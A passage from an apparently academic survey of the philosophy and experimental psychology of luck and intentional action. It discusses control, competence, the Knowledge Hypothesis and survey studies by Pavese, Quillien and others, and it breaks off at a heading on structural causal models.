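If control is measured by success rates, someone can win a game of chance intentionally when the odds are good enough. In an example that Mele and Moser credit to Michael Costa, Mike will win twenty dollars unless he throws two sixes. He throws the dice to win, and does. (Shepherd puts his chance of winning near 92 per cent, but it is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent.) Mele and Moser say that Mike has no control over which sides land face up, and so did not throw a winning number intentionally. Shepherd says that he did, and admits that this sounds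 wrong. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash sometimes does everything he can and still misses, because a normally reliable process misfires. Shepherd concludes that reliability is the most we can ask of anyone. He also follows Joshua Gert in denying that an agent must be able to shift the odds. Someone who triggers a device with a 92 per cent chance of killing another person plainly kills intentionally if it works, although she can do nothing about the 8 per cent chance that it fails.

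Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, takes the opposite view of dice. In his game, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins if any other number comes up. The player should expect to win, but Kirley thinks that winning is still sheer luck. He distinguishes flukes, which the agent did not fully have the power to bring about, from successes that merely surprise the agent. If a dancer with stage fright is convinced that she will stumble, her flawless performance surprises her but is not a fluke. The distinction usefully shows that confidence is a poor guide to luck, but it does not settle the disagreement about dice. Rolling a die and triggering an unreliable bomb have the same structure, so anyone who thinks that only the bomber acts intentionally needs a reason other than the odds or the agent's influence over them.

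### Sensitivity and competence

Other philosophers have tried to define control without counting successes. In 1979, Peacocke proposed an especially strict test of whether behaviour depends on the content of the intention. As Shepherd reports it, a one-to-one function must map each possible intention to its own behaviour. Erasmus Mayr objected with an example from Scott Sehon. A baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour, and does, moves it intentionally, even though his muscles are imprecise enough that it might also have moved at 70 had he tried for 69 or 71.

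Bishop's looser definition of control requires behaviour to vary with the intention only over a wide enough range. The pitcher meets this condition because he would have thrown more slowly if he had meant to throw at 40. Mayr's other example is harder to handle. One man can wiggle his ears, but only on or off. Another man cannot wiggle his, but today his intention to do so happens to move them through a freak chain of causes. In both cases the ears would not have moved without the intention and do not respond to finer differences in it, so a test of sensitivity gives the same result for both men. Shepherd distinguishes them by how often each could do it again.

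Bishop defines control by varying the intention, whereas Shepherd keeps the plan fixed and varies the circumstances. Shepherd imagines someone who can carry out one particular plan in all sorts of conditions but could not carry out even a slightly different plan. He says she has control over that plan. On Bishop's definition she would have none, although she is at least as dependable as most people.

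Ernest Sosa requires that a success manifest the agent's competence. For Sosa, a competence has three layers, which he illustrates with driving. The driver needs the skill, has to be in the right shape (awake and sober), and has to be in the right situation (with a working car and passable roads). Having the competence and succeeding is not enough, because the success might have another source. Sosa compares this with a fragile glass that is about to smash on the floor when a ray powerful enough to shatter an iron dumbbell destroys it. The glass's breaking does not manifest its fragility. Sosa does not define manifestation, but he thinks we recognise it when we see it.

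Sosa and Shepherd disagree about an archer. In Shepherd's example, Robin shoots at a target round a bend that he cannot see past. Beyond the bend, a strange wind pushes the arrow off course, but its tail brushes a tree, which puts it back. Sosa says that a similar shot succeeds with the help of lucky gusts and so does not manifest the archer's competence in the right way. Shepherd replies that this depends on whether the gusts are lucky. If the wind and the tree always do this, they are part of how things work there, and Robin hits the target intentionally. Shepherd suspects that people who deny this are imagining that the wind might easily have blown differently. He may be right about some of them. Others may deny it because Robin does not know about half the arrow's route, which would still be true if the wind always blew the same way.

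### Knowing that the means is a means

Pavese and colleagues think that ignorance of this kind can itself explain why a success is not intentional. Their Knowledge Hypothesis is that intentional action is partly explained by knowledge of how to perform the action, by which they mean knowledge that a certain means is a means to the result. They credit John Gibbons with motivating the idea in 2001 and cite Hawley's story of Susie in support. Susie does not know that tapping the box is a way to annoy Joe, and smoking is not one, so she knows of no way to annoy him. The hypothesis concerns complex actions. In this paper they leave aside the simplest actions, such as lifting a finger, which may need no means.

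Pavese and colleagues require knowledge because a belief can be true by luck. In an example that Edmund Gettier published in 1963, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but he did not know it. Pavese and colleagues use the term epistemic luck for luck that keeps a true belief from being knowledge, and they claim that it can also keep a successful action from being intentional.

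This hypothesis helps with Fred and his multiple-choice test, a case that was a problem for every version of matching. Fred has a decent reason to believe that *b* is the answer, since he is looking at his own circle, but he does not know it, because the belief is true only by luck. The hypothesis does not help with the climber, who knows that opening his hand would release the rope. Knowledge of the means can therefore be at most one ingredient of intentional action, which is all that Pavese and colleagues claim.

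Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese went further in 2021 and proposed that control itself consists in knowledge. Carter and Shepherd's *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (2023) describes the theory as holding that someone controls what she is doing if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it. Beddor and Pavese support the theory with a story in which Artemis, the goddess of the hunt, shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. The arrow goes through the statue and into a real deer behind it. Artemis correctly believes that she is shooting a deer, but she does not know it. She also does not control whether she shoots a deer, and Beddor and Pavese think that her lack of knowledge explains her lack of control.

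Carter and Shepherd agree that Artemis lacks both knowledge and control, but doubt that the lack of knowledge explains the lack of control. They use Sosa's example of Simone, a trainee pilot. Trainees go to sleep strapped into a cockpit, and when they wake they cannot tell whether they are in a real plane or a simulator. Simone happens to be in a real plane, and shoots accurately. She does not know that she is hitting real targets, because she could so easily have been in a simulator, but her shots are well controlled. Carter and Shepherd also suspect that the theory is circular. Exercising one's knowledge of how to do something seems to involve carrying out an intention in the right way, and the natural explanation of "the right way" is that the agent is in control.

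Simone's case counts against the claim that control is knowledge of what one is doing, but it counts less against the weaker hypothesis about means. Simone may not know whether her targets are real, but she can know that lining up the sights and firing is a way to hit whatever is in front of her. Artemis has the same sort of general knowledge about bows, but her plan depends on a false belief about the particular thing she is aiming at, which she takes to be a deer. Whether the hypothesis excludes her therefore depends on how specifically it describes the means. To exclude her, Pavese and colleagues would need to say that the means she had to know about was shooting at that object, and not merely shooting at deer.

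### The carbon copier and the light bulb

The best-known objection to knowledge requirements is older than any of these theories. Donald Davidson imagined himself pressing hard as he wrote on a pile of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, intending to make ten legible copies. He does not know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. But if the tenth copy is legible, he said, he is certainly making the copies intentionally.

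Davidson originally used the copier example against Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Two defenders of Anscombe, Michael Thompson and Will Small, reply by adding details to the example. Kirley calls their versions the mundane copier and the desperate copier. The mundane copier checks the bottom sheet, and if the writing has not gone through, he takes out the good copies and starts again with the rest. He can know all along that he is making ten copies, just as a driver who takes a wrong turn still knows that she is driving home. The desperate copier has only one attempt. Thompson and Small accept that he does not know whether he is making ten copies, but say that if he succeeds, it will be by luck. Thompson compares him to a man who buys a lottery ticket.

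Kirley rejects the comparison because the desperate copier, if he succeeds, shows an ability to make ten copies at once that he could use again under similar conditions, while a lottery winner shows no such ability. This seems right if the copier presses hard enough most of the time, since his success is then dependable and he lacks only confidence. If he succeeds once in a thousand attempts, Thompson's comparison is fair. Davidson does not say how often the copier would succeed, so his example cannot settle much.

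Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, discuss an agent whose skill is beyond doubt. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got 212 base hits, succeeding in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, when the major-league average was about 26 per cent. Shepherd and Carter think that he got many of these hits intentionally, since years of practice went into every swing. But even if he believed in mid-swing that he was getting a hit, he would not usually have known it, because he failed nearly two times in three. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with much more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is. Similar cases occur in ordinary life, as when someone tries to crack an egg without spilling any yolk.

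These cases show that intentional action does not require knowing that one is succeeding, but the hypothesis about means is a separate claim. Pavese and colleagues reply that although the carbon copier does not know how to make carbon copies, he does know how to do things that are a possible means of making them, such as pressing hard. But "possible means" is a weak condition. Buying a ticket is a possible means of winning the lottery, and everyone who buys one knows it. The condition will not exclude lucky winners unless it sets a minimum for how likely the means is to work.

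In 2020 Pavese proposed such a condition, which Shepherd and Carter discuss. The agent has to know that she is likely enough to succeed by the means she uses, and how likely is enough depends on the task. Her example is Archie, an archer who hits his target although a gust of wind could easily have spoiled the shot. Archie could not have known that this arrow would hit, but he could know that shooting this way usually hits in normal conditions. The same answer would work for Pujols, who presumably knew how good he was.

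Shepherd and Carter respond with examples of two basketball players. Ticha makes a certain shot half the time but, being a pessimist, believes that her chance is about a quarter. Marcus makes 35 per cent of his shots and is certain that each one is going in. According to Shepherd and Carter, both sometimes score intentionally despite their false beliefs about their chances. Ticha is the weaker counterexample, because if one chance in four is enough for a difficult shot, she may still know that she is sufficiently likely to score and be wrong only about the exact figure. Marcus is a stronger counterexample. He correctly believes that he is sufficiently likely to score, but only because he believes something absurd, so it is hard to call that knowledge, and just as hard to deny that he scores on purpose.

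Yuri Cath's lucky light bulb case, from 2011, tests a different point, because the agent's belief about the means is true, specific and well supported. Charlie has never changed a light bulb, so he looks up the instructions in a guidebook. The book's resentful author filled it with false instructions, but in Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happens to be correct. Charlie believes what he reads. Cath judges that Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb, although he does not know that the way described in the book is a way to do it. If Charlie then changes the bulb, it seems natural to say that he does so intentionally. Pavese and colleagues report that Cath, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Moss have all rejected the Knowledge Hypothesis because it seems possible to act intentionally on a belief that is true by luck.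 They reply that the objection rests on disputed judgements about a few cases, and that in other cases the same kind of luck does seem to prevent the action from being intentional.

Fred's case looks like one of those others, so a defender of either view has to explain why he and Charlie seem different. A plausible explanation is that Charlie has more control. He was lucky to come by the instructions, but once he has them he can change bulbs for the rest of his life. Fred's slip gave him the answer to a single question, and the same habit of circling the wrong letter would usually lose him marks. Luck in acquiring a plan seems to matter less when the plan keeps working. If that is correct, Fred's unreliable method spoils his success and also explains his lack of knowledge.

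Setiya's own objection is that some intentional actions do not need a belief about means. To clench his fist, he needs only the intention and a disposition to carry it out, and he could have both without believing that he could clench his fist by intending to. Pavese replied in 2018 that people can ordinarily include such actions in larger plans, and that someone could not do this with clenching her fist if she lacked that belief even after considering the question. Shepherd answers that this supports only a weaker rule, that the agent must not believe she will probably fail. He also uses two sprinters, Dan and Dave, to argue that beliefs do not explain differences in success. They have had the same training and have the same beliefs about how to sprint, but only Dan can run 100 metres in under ten seconds, because their bodies differ. The example shows that knowledge is not enough for success,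 but not that it is unnecessary, since Dan might have failed without his. Shepherd's weaker rule also cannot explain what is wrong with Susie, who fully expects to annoy Joe.

People can also be wrong about the means without relying on the mistake. Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, describes Billy, a competent cyclist who believes that you start a right turn by steering right. Cyclists typically start by steering slightly left, as Billy does when he rides. Kearl thinks that Billy turns intentionally and that his riding manifests a kind of knowledge he cannot put into words, whereas a beginner at darts who hits the bullseye on his first throw has no such knowledge. Susie's case differs from Billy's because she would not light up without her false belief, whereas his has no effect on how he steers. This difference weakens any attempt to defend her by saying that some part of her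 likewise knows about the box.

### Where matching and robustness come apart

Matching is different from robustness, which is the degree to which the same agent would still have succeeded had circumstances been somewhat different. Each can occur without the other:

| | Success is robust | Success is not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Route matches the plan** | Nash scores a free throw, as he does 92 times in 100 | A novice's first dart hits the bullseye along the path he pictured |
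| **Route does not match the plan** | Susie annoys Joe, but by tapping the box | The gunman misses, and the pigs trample his victim |

Everyone agrees that Nash acts intentionally and that the gunman does not kill intentionally. The disagreements concern the novice and Susie:

| Did the agent do it intentionally? | Nash | Novice | Susie | Gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
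| Control, as Shepherd defines it | Yes | No | Apparently yes | No |
| Competence, as Sosa defines it | Yes | No | Probably no | No |
| Knowledge of the means | Yes | No | No | No, if the success has to come from using the knowledge |

The last entry needs its qualification because the gunman knows that shooting people is a way to kill them, but he did not kill anyone that way. Defenders of the Knowledge Hypothesis therefore also have to address how the result came about, which the hypothesis alone does not cover.

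Shepherd does not discuss Susie, but she seems to meet all his conditions. Her plan causes her to smoke. Her behaviour fits the parts of the plan she had to perform, and Joe ends up annoyed, which was her goal. She can repeat this at will. A bad habit is an ordinary way to annoy people, and following her plan reliably gets the result as long as she keeps tapping.

Shepherd could try to avoid this verdict. He says that events the agent does not represent as furthering her plan are not under her control, and Susie does not represent the tapping that way. But Robin does not represent the wind or the tree that way either, and Shepherd counts his shot as intentional when they are regular. A better reply is that Robin's arrow hits the target, whereas Susie's smoke does nothing to Joe. Shepherd would then have to require that the step in the plan contribute to the result, as well as reliably indicate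 that the result will follow. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns the route to the result and does not follow from success rates alone. Sosa could say that Susie's success manifests only a habit of tapping boxes, not a competence at annoying people. That sounds right, but he leaves manifestation undefined, so he could not prove it to someone who disagreed.

### A hundred evenings

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of circumstances. Suppose that Susie's friend Tess also wants to annoy Joe and knows that the tapping annoys him. Both women are tested separately over 100 evenings, and on eight of them Joe is too tired to be annoyed by anything. Sometimes the cigarettes come in a soft packet, which makes no noise. Tess then taps an empty box she keeps in her bag, while Susie smokes as usual.

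| Circumstances (100 evenings each) | Tess, true belief | Susie, false belief |
|---|---|---|
| A box every evening | 92 | 92 |
| A box on 60 evenings, a soft packet on 40 | 92 | 55 |
| A soft packet every evening | 92 | 0 |

In the mixed set, five of Joe's tired evenings are evenings with a box. On evenings with a box, the two women have the same control over annoying Joe. Changing the weather or the brand of cigarettes would not affect this, and loud music would reduce how often each woman annoys him by the same amount. Susie is at a disadvantage only in circumstances that separate smoking from audible tapping.

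A false belief can also help in some circumstances. Harriet clears the bar more often than she would with perfect eyesight, but she might lose this advantage in a long competition, where every unnecessary effort tires her.

The figures 92, 55 and 0 are all correct measures of what Susie can generally do, and Shepherd would be content to report them side by side. But the question of whether she annoyed Joe intentionally last Tuesday needs one answer. Shepherd tells us to start from what Tuesday was actually like and include the ways it might realistically have varied. If Susie always buys the same brand in a box, the set of circumstances excludes soft packets, and she did it intentionally. If she buys whatever the kiosk has, soft packets count too, her success rate drops to 0.55, and we have to decide whether that is enough. A rate of 0.36 was enough for Pujols. Whether Susie acted intentionally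 would then depend partly on what the kiosk had in stock, even though it sold her a box on Tuesday.

The Knowledge Hypothesis avoids this result, since Susie does not know the means, whatever the kiosk sells. But her ignorance affects her results only when the packets vary. Counting successes on evenings with a box would not reveal which of the two women was right about Joe.

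## How people judge lucky successes

Much of the argument about Susie rests on what philosophers find natural to say about her, which may depend on the theories they hold. In surveys, people with no theory to defend judge similar cases. Pavese and colleagues ran several such surveys because critics had dismissed the Knowledge Hypothesis as counterintuitive based on a few cases.

### Two mistakes that cancel out

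In their first study, Alvin works at a barn supply company where two colleagues, Ed and Susan, are up for promotion. A usually trustworthy friend tells him that Ed got it. Alvin also seems to remember that a certain email address is Ed's. He writes a short message congratulating "Our New Supervisor" and sends it to that address. In fact, Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so the message reaches the right person. In the control version, Alvin correctly believes from the start that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

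The 478 American participants each read one version of this story or of one of two others built the same way. They then rated three statements from -50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). For Alvin's story, the statements were that he knows the new supervisor has this address, that he knows how to email the new supervisor, and that he intentionally emailed the new supervisor. Average agreement that the agent acted intentionally was 43.1 in the control versions and -9.8 in the lucky ones, a gap of 1.85 standard deviations.

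Pavese and colleagues answer the objection that Alvin's success is just another case of causal deviance by pointing out that nothing interferes with the email on its way. They also ran a second study in which the route to success is ordinary. Alvin's employer makes everyone enter a Christmas lottery for a cruise. Alvin hates cruises, so he wants to lose. He picks a number at random between one and a million, and loses. In the control version, he knows from a reliable source that the chief executive has rigged the draw, and he picks a number other than the winning one.

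The remaining studies used actions that people clearly do plan, since one could still object that nobody can plan to lose a fair lottery. Mary, a desert guide, leads her thirsty group north towards what looks like water. It is a mirage, but a hidden pool happens to be in the same place. Silvia, a wartime spy, has to send a radio signal at exactly 4 p.m. on Tuesday. Her clock shows 4 p.m., so she sends the signal. It is 4 p.m., but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

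| Average agreement (control version / lucky version) | Participants | Knows the relevant fact | Knows how to do it | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: email and similar stories | 478 | 33.4 / -13.6 | 40.0 / 3.8 | 43.1 / -9.8 |
| Study 2: lottery | 157 | 42.1 / 15.4 | 39.0 / -6.7 | 43.7 / 2.1 |
| Study 3a: mirage | 159 | 9.3 / -26.3 | 18.1 / -19.4 | 28.3 / -10.8 |
| Study 3b: stopped clock | 157 | 39.5 / -12.2 | 44.4 / 40.3 | 44.2 / 13.9 |
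| Study 3c: stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 41.1 / -12.8 | 46.5 / 31.3 | 46.4 / 11.5 |

Luck lowered ratings of intentional action every time. The lottery result fits poorly with Shepherd's view that control is a success rate. Alvin's method of losing works 999,999 times in a million, yet participants were, on average, neutral about whether he lost intentionally.

In Study 3b, luck made no reliable difference to whether people thought Silvia knew how to send the signal on time. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants had taken the question to be about what she can usually do, so in Study 3c they asked whether she knew how to do it on Tuesday, using her device. The lucky version now scored lower, though still well above neutral.

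### Whether the two kinds of luck only occur together

These results fit the Knowledge Hypothesis, but they also fit a rival view, on which one kind of luck keeps a belief from being knowledge, another keeps a success from being intentional, and the stories contain both. Pavese and colleagues argue against this view by elimination. They say the second kind of luck can't be causal deviance, because the lottery case has none, or a departure from the agent's plan, because Mary and Silvia do what they planned. A lack of skill might explain all the ratings of intentional action, but if skill has nothing to do with knowledge, a lack of it does not explain why luck also lowers the ratings of knowing how. They prefer one explanation for the whole pattern to a separate one for each study, though they concede that arguments of this kind are rarely conclusive.

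They also ran mediation analyses, which estimate how much of one factor's effect on another passes through a third. In every study for which they report one, part of the effect of luck on ratings of intentional action passed through the two ratings of knowledge. When they controlled for both ratings, about three quarters of the effect remained in Study 1 and about a quarter in the lottery study. Knowledge may therefore be part of what people respond to, but something else could account for a good deal of the effect.

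The wording may also have contributed. The lucky versions of the lottery, mirage and clock stories include an explicit statement that the agent succeeded by luck, and the control versions do not. Reading that Mary found water "by incredible luck" gives people a reason to deny that she found it intentionally, whatever she knew. The story of Alvin's email is better evidence in this respect, because it mentions that he was wrong twice but does not mention luck.

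In an earlier survey, from 2019, Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd gave participants a version of the light bulb case in which Charlie happens to pick the only accurate manual in a library full of fakes. Participants tended to agree that he knows how to change a bulb, which seemed to show that luck of this kind does not matter. But Pavese and colleagues point out that participants also tended to agree that he knows that the book's method is a way to change one. If participants thought he had this knowledge, the case cannot show what they would say about someone who lacks it.

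### Whether the desire caused the result

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, explain such judgements without giving knowledge a special role. They propose that people consider a result intentional if the agent's attitude towards it caused it in the way that people ordinarily expect attitudes to cause results. Ordinarily, a person's desires and beliefs lead her to choose an action, which leads to the result. Suppose a king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would like a bridge, and build one without asking him. His desire caused the bridge, but not through any decision of his, so he did not build it intentionally.

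Quillien and German's account resembles Davidson's theory, including his phrase "in the right way". But they are describing the everyday concept of intentional action, not defining intentional action itself, so for them the right way is whatever ordinary people expect.

*Luck and intentional action* (Quillien, 2026) applies the theory to luck. People treat causation as a matter of degree. Lightning and oxygen are both necessary for a forest fire, but most people would name the lightning as the cause. According to the research the paper draws on, people consider something a strong cause if the result would not have happened without it and it would still have led to the result had the background been slightly different. A lucky agent's desire usually fails the second test, because it is easy to imagine her wanting the same thing and not getting it.

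Quillien's first study reused four stories that Joshua Knobe had published in 2003. In two of them, Jake wants to win a rifle contest and hits the bullseye. He is an expert in one version. In the other he isn't very good, his hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet lands on the bullseye. The other two stories repeat the skilled shot and the lucky one, but the target is Jake's aunt, whose money he will inherit. All 198 participants whose answers Quillien analysed read all four stories and rated statements from 1 to 7.

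Averaged over the contest and the murder, people's agreement that the agent acted intentionally was 6.65 for the expert and 5.19 for the bungler. Their agreement with the causal judgement, that the result happened because he wanted it, was almost the same, at 6.56 and 5.35. Skill made much less difference to both ratings in the murder than in the contest. Quillien estimates that the causal judgement mediates 64 per cent of the effect of skill on judgements of intention (95 per cent confidence interval 56 to 73 per cent).

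Quillien cautions that the analysis behind that figure assumes that skill affects the causal judgement, which then affects the judgement about intention. The analysis cannot test whether this order is correct. People might first decide that Jake hit the target intentionally and therefore agree that it happened because he wanted it to. Quillien also did not preregister the mediation analyses. The story does not isolate skill either, because the bungler's hand slips. An expert whose hand slipped might have got a low rating too.

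Quillien also asked whether the agent knew how to get the result and whether pulling the trigger made that result more likely. When he used all three ratings to predict judgements of intention, the causal rating was the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.46, compared with 0.33 for knowing how and 0.14 for raising the probability.

One worry is that "he hit it because he wanted to" may be little more than a paraphrase of "he hit it intentionally", in which case the two ratings would agree whichever theory was correct. Quillien replies that Quillien and German found the two judgements to differ in a situation where their theory says they should. That makes a mere paraphrase less likely, but the causal question is still closer in wording to the question about intention than the competing questions are.

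### True odds and believed odds

Skilled agents usually expect to succeed, so the marksman stories cannot show whether people care about the agent's real chances of success or the chances she thinks she has. In other stories, the two differ.

Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman described Earl, an excellent bowler who believes that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. They are ordinary wooden pins, and he knocks them down easily. Quillien reports that most people said Earl knocked them down intentionally.

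In *Probability and intentional action*, Ericson, Denison and colleagues (2023) varied the odds in five experiments with 1,410 participants in total. Several of the experiments involved gumball machines. In one story that Quillien describes, a girl cannot see into the machine and believes that most of the gumballs are yummy, when most are yucky. She gets one of the few yummy ones, but most participants denied that she did so intentionally. This is a clear case of success through false belief, since her belief about the contents made the machine look like a good bet.

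High odds alone did not lead people to rate a success as strongly intentional either. Ericson and colleagues conclude that people look for something the agent did to improve her odds. Participants judged that someone who got a pink gumball from a mostly pink machine did so more intentionally if she could have used a mostly grey machine instead. Quillien's explanation is that wanting pink affects the outcome only when there is a choice of machines. With only one machine available, a person who wanted a grey gumball would have used it too and would probably have got a pink one.

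The bowler and the gumball girl suggest that the true odds matter more than the believed ones, but a rigged game show complicates this. *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer’s Puzzle* (Pavese and Henne, 2023) describes Jane, who can push a button that is supposed to open one of ten doors at random. She knows a car is behind door three. She pushes the button, door three opens, and she wins the car. In two variants, the button is fixed so that it always opens door three. Among 213 participants who read that Jane doesn't know this, average agreement that she intentionally opened door three was -19.5 on a scale from -50 to 50. Among 211 who read that she does know, it was 44.4.

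| | Odds the agent believes in | True odds | Did people say it was intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl knocks down the pins | Almost none | Very good | Mostly yes |
| The girl gets a yummy gumball | Good | Poor | Mostly no |
| Jane opens door three, unaware of the fix | One in ten | Certain | No, on average |
| Jane opens door three, aware of the fix | Certain | Certain | Yes, on average |

Earl and the unaware Jane both have much better odds than they think, yet people judge them differently. This may be because Earl knows how to bowl, whatever he believes about the pins, while Jane has no idea how to open door three. But this explanation works only if knowing how does not include knowing that one is likely enough to succeed, and Pavese's answer to the carbon copier was that it does.

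Quillien speculates that people imagine normal circumstances when they consider what might have happened. A rigged button is abnormal, unlike wooden pins, so they imagine Jane pushing a truly random button. His account can also explain door three more simply, since Jane would have pushed the same button if she had wanted any other door, and so her desire for door three made no difference. That explanation does not extend to the car, because she would not have pushed the button if she hadn't wanted the car. Average agreement that the unaware Jane won the car intentionally was -7.8, so the causal account needs the speculative explanation to account for that judgment.

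Quillien's third study tested how knowledge and odds combine. Liz wants a green gumball. A button marked G draws from a mostly green container and a button marked P from a mostly purple one, but the machine occasionally draws from the wrong container. In every version, Liz presses G and gets a green gumball. The versions differ in whether she knows what the buttons do or presses one at random, and in which container the gumball comes from. On the causal theory, the container should affect people's judgments more when Liz knows what the buttons do, because only then does her desire explain which one she pressed. The know-how and probability theories make no prediction about this.

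The 142 participants rated how intentional Liz's action was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.88 when she knew what the buttons did and 2.91 when she did not. It was 4.65 when the machine worked normally and 3.14 after a mix-up. As Quillien had predicted, the mix-up lowered ratings more when Liz knew about the buttons. Causal ratings showed the same pattern, but ratings of knowing how and of raising the probability did not. Causal ratings alone explained 57 per cent of the variation in judgements of intention, while the other two together explained 44 per cent. This is Quillien's best evidence because it tested a prediction that could have failed. It would be stronger if he had not had to exclude 56 of the original 198 participants for getting a comprehension question wrong.

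He also thinks the study counts against explanations in terms of control, because Liz has no control over anything once she has pressed the button. This is true in the everyday sense of control, but not in Shepherd's. The mix-up lowers Liz's success rate in similar circumstances, so it also lowers her control on Shepherd's measure.

### Kraemer's puzzle

Jane's case also illustrates a puzzle that R. J. Butler raised in 1978 and Eric Kraemer refined the same year. People sometimes seem to call an end intentional but not the means to it. In one example, Brown needs to roll a six with a fair die to win a game. He rolls one and wins. It sounds right to say that he won intentionally but wrong to say that he rolled a six intentionally, even though the two were equally likely.

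Kraemer thought Brown had more control over winning than over rolling a six, because he could have opted out of the game. E. J. Lowe objected that Brown could equally have opted out of rolling the die. Florian Cova and colleagues suggested in 2012 that "intentionally" is ambiguous, and sometimes means that the agent wanted the result and sometimes that she controlled it. Pavese and Henne propose that Brown knows a way to win, which is to play and roll a six, but knows no way to roll a six.

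They tested this on 843 participants with four harmless stories, including the one about Jane and the random button. Average agreement that the agent knew how was 12.9 for the end and -28.4 for the means. Average agreement that the agent acted intentionally was -11.0 for the end and -28.0 for the means. This gap in judgements of intention disappeared once they allowed for the gap in knowing how. It also disappeared when Jane knew that the button was fixed. But on average, participants still disagreed that the end was intentional, though less strongly than they did for the means.

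Pavese and Henne tested this more directly by randomly assigning 598 people to read about either the aware or the unaware Jane. They expected the difference between ratings of the end and the means to be smaller when she was aware. It was smaller for know-how, but they found no reliable evidence that it was smaller for intention. They suspected that the study was still too small to detect this, and they report finding the expected pattern in a later experiment about a killing, where the effect is larger.

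Quillien's second study, with 673 participants, compared a harmless story with the story of a killing. Sally pushes a button to draw a ball from a container of mostly purple balls, and wins a car because it is green. Joan pulls a lever that shoots a lethal arrow down one of ten paths at random. Bill, whom she wants to kill, is at the end of path eight, and that is where the arrow goes. Each participant judged either the end or the means, from 1 to 7:

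| Average agreement | Sally wins the car | Sally gets a green ball | Joan kills Bill | Joan sends the arrow down path eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did it intentionally | 2.70 | 2.20 | 6.01 | 2.62 |
| It happened because she wanted it | 2.22 | 2.20 | 5.39 | 2.68 |
| She knows how to do it | 4.36 | 2.88 | 5.01 | 2.13 |
| Her action made it more probable | 4.82 | 4.15 | 6.31 | 4.74 |

The causal theory explains Joan's case well. If she had not wanted to kill Bill, she would not have pulled the lever, and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would have pulled the same lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. The theory explains Sally's case less well. People rated her win as slightly more intentional than her getting a green ball, but saw no difference in how far her desires had caused each outcome. Quillien accepts that something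 else may explain part of the effect. Know-how ratings do differ in Sally's case, which favours Pavese and Henne's account there.

The results also bear on Shaffer's condition, that anyone who intentionally brings about an end must intentionally bring about the means. Most people seem to think that Joan killed Bill intentionally but didn't intentionally send the arrow down path eight, even though the arrow does exactly what her plan required. So the condition doesn't describe how people use the word "intentionally", whatever its merits as philosophy.

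### What the ratings are evidence of

People's judgements about cases differ from the definitions they give. In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked students to write down what it means to do something intentionally. Quillien and German report that the answers mentioned desire, belief that the action would lead to the result, intention, skill and awareness of what one is doing. Earl lacks that belief, yet most people say he knocked down the pins intentionally. Surveys about cases can therefore reveal features of the concept that people leave out when they define it. They can also provide evidence against a philosopher who rejects a theory because "we" would never say what it implies.

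It is less clear how much the survey results reveal about intentional action itself. Pavese and colleagues defend using them as evidence by pointing out that philosophers have always relied on judgements about cases, and that a survey at least checks whether others share those judgements, but many people can share a mistake. Participants also disagreed more than the averages suggest. In the lucky versions of Study 1, the mean rating for intentional action was -9.8 with a standard deviation of 37.7, so many participants must have thought that the agent acted intentionally.

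Moral disapproval may also distort the ratings. In *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, Alicke and Rose argue that people who want to blame someone interpret the evidence to support the blame, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In one study they describe, a man driving to see his dying mother stops on the way, either to help accident victims or to sell drugs, and arrives too late. In some versions, he would have been too late even without stopping. People judged the helper the same way in all versions, but they blamed the drug dealer more, and considered him more of a cause, when he could have arrived in time without stopping.

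On this view, a high causal rating can result from blame rather than be an independent reason for it. That would make the murder stories poor evidence for Quillien's theory, since the wish to blame Joan could raise both the causal and intention ratings. In his first study, people thought the bungling marksman knew better how to hit his aunt than how to hit a bullseye, although she may have been the easier target. The gumball stories are safer evidence because there is nothing to blame Liz for.

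Susie's case is difficult because she relies on a false belief and yet can succeed at will, and none of these stories combines those two features. The girl with the gumball relies on a false belief but would usually fail. The unaware Jane would always succeed, but she doesn't rely on a false belief, since she would have pushed the button even more eagerly had she known the truth. If Susie lights up only to annoy Joe, then he is annoyed because she wants him to be, and that would still be true if the evening had gone a little differently. Quillien's theory therefore seems to imply that people will say she annoyed him intentionally, while the Knowledge Hypothesis seems to imply that they will deny it. A survey about Susie could test these predictions.

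Even a unanimous answer about Silvia would not settle how anyone ought to assess her. Participants in Study 3b thought that she knew how to send the signal on time, but were lukewarm about whether she had done so intentionally on Tuesday. Both judgements are reasonable, but an officer deciding whether she can use the same clock on Wednesday also needs to know that it has stopped.

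## Formal definitions of intention and where they stop

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough for a program to determine what an agent intends. Some wanted specifications for artificial agents, and others wanted to judge whether such an agent intended the harm it caused. A formal definition starts from a description of what an agent believes and wants, and anyone who accepts that description can calculate whether the agent intended a given outcome. The answer may still be wrong, but the calculation shows what it depends on.

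Chisholm's driver is a standard test case in this literature too. In the version that computer scientists use, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

### Structural causal models

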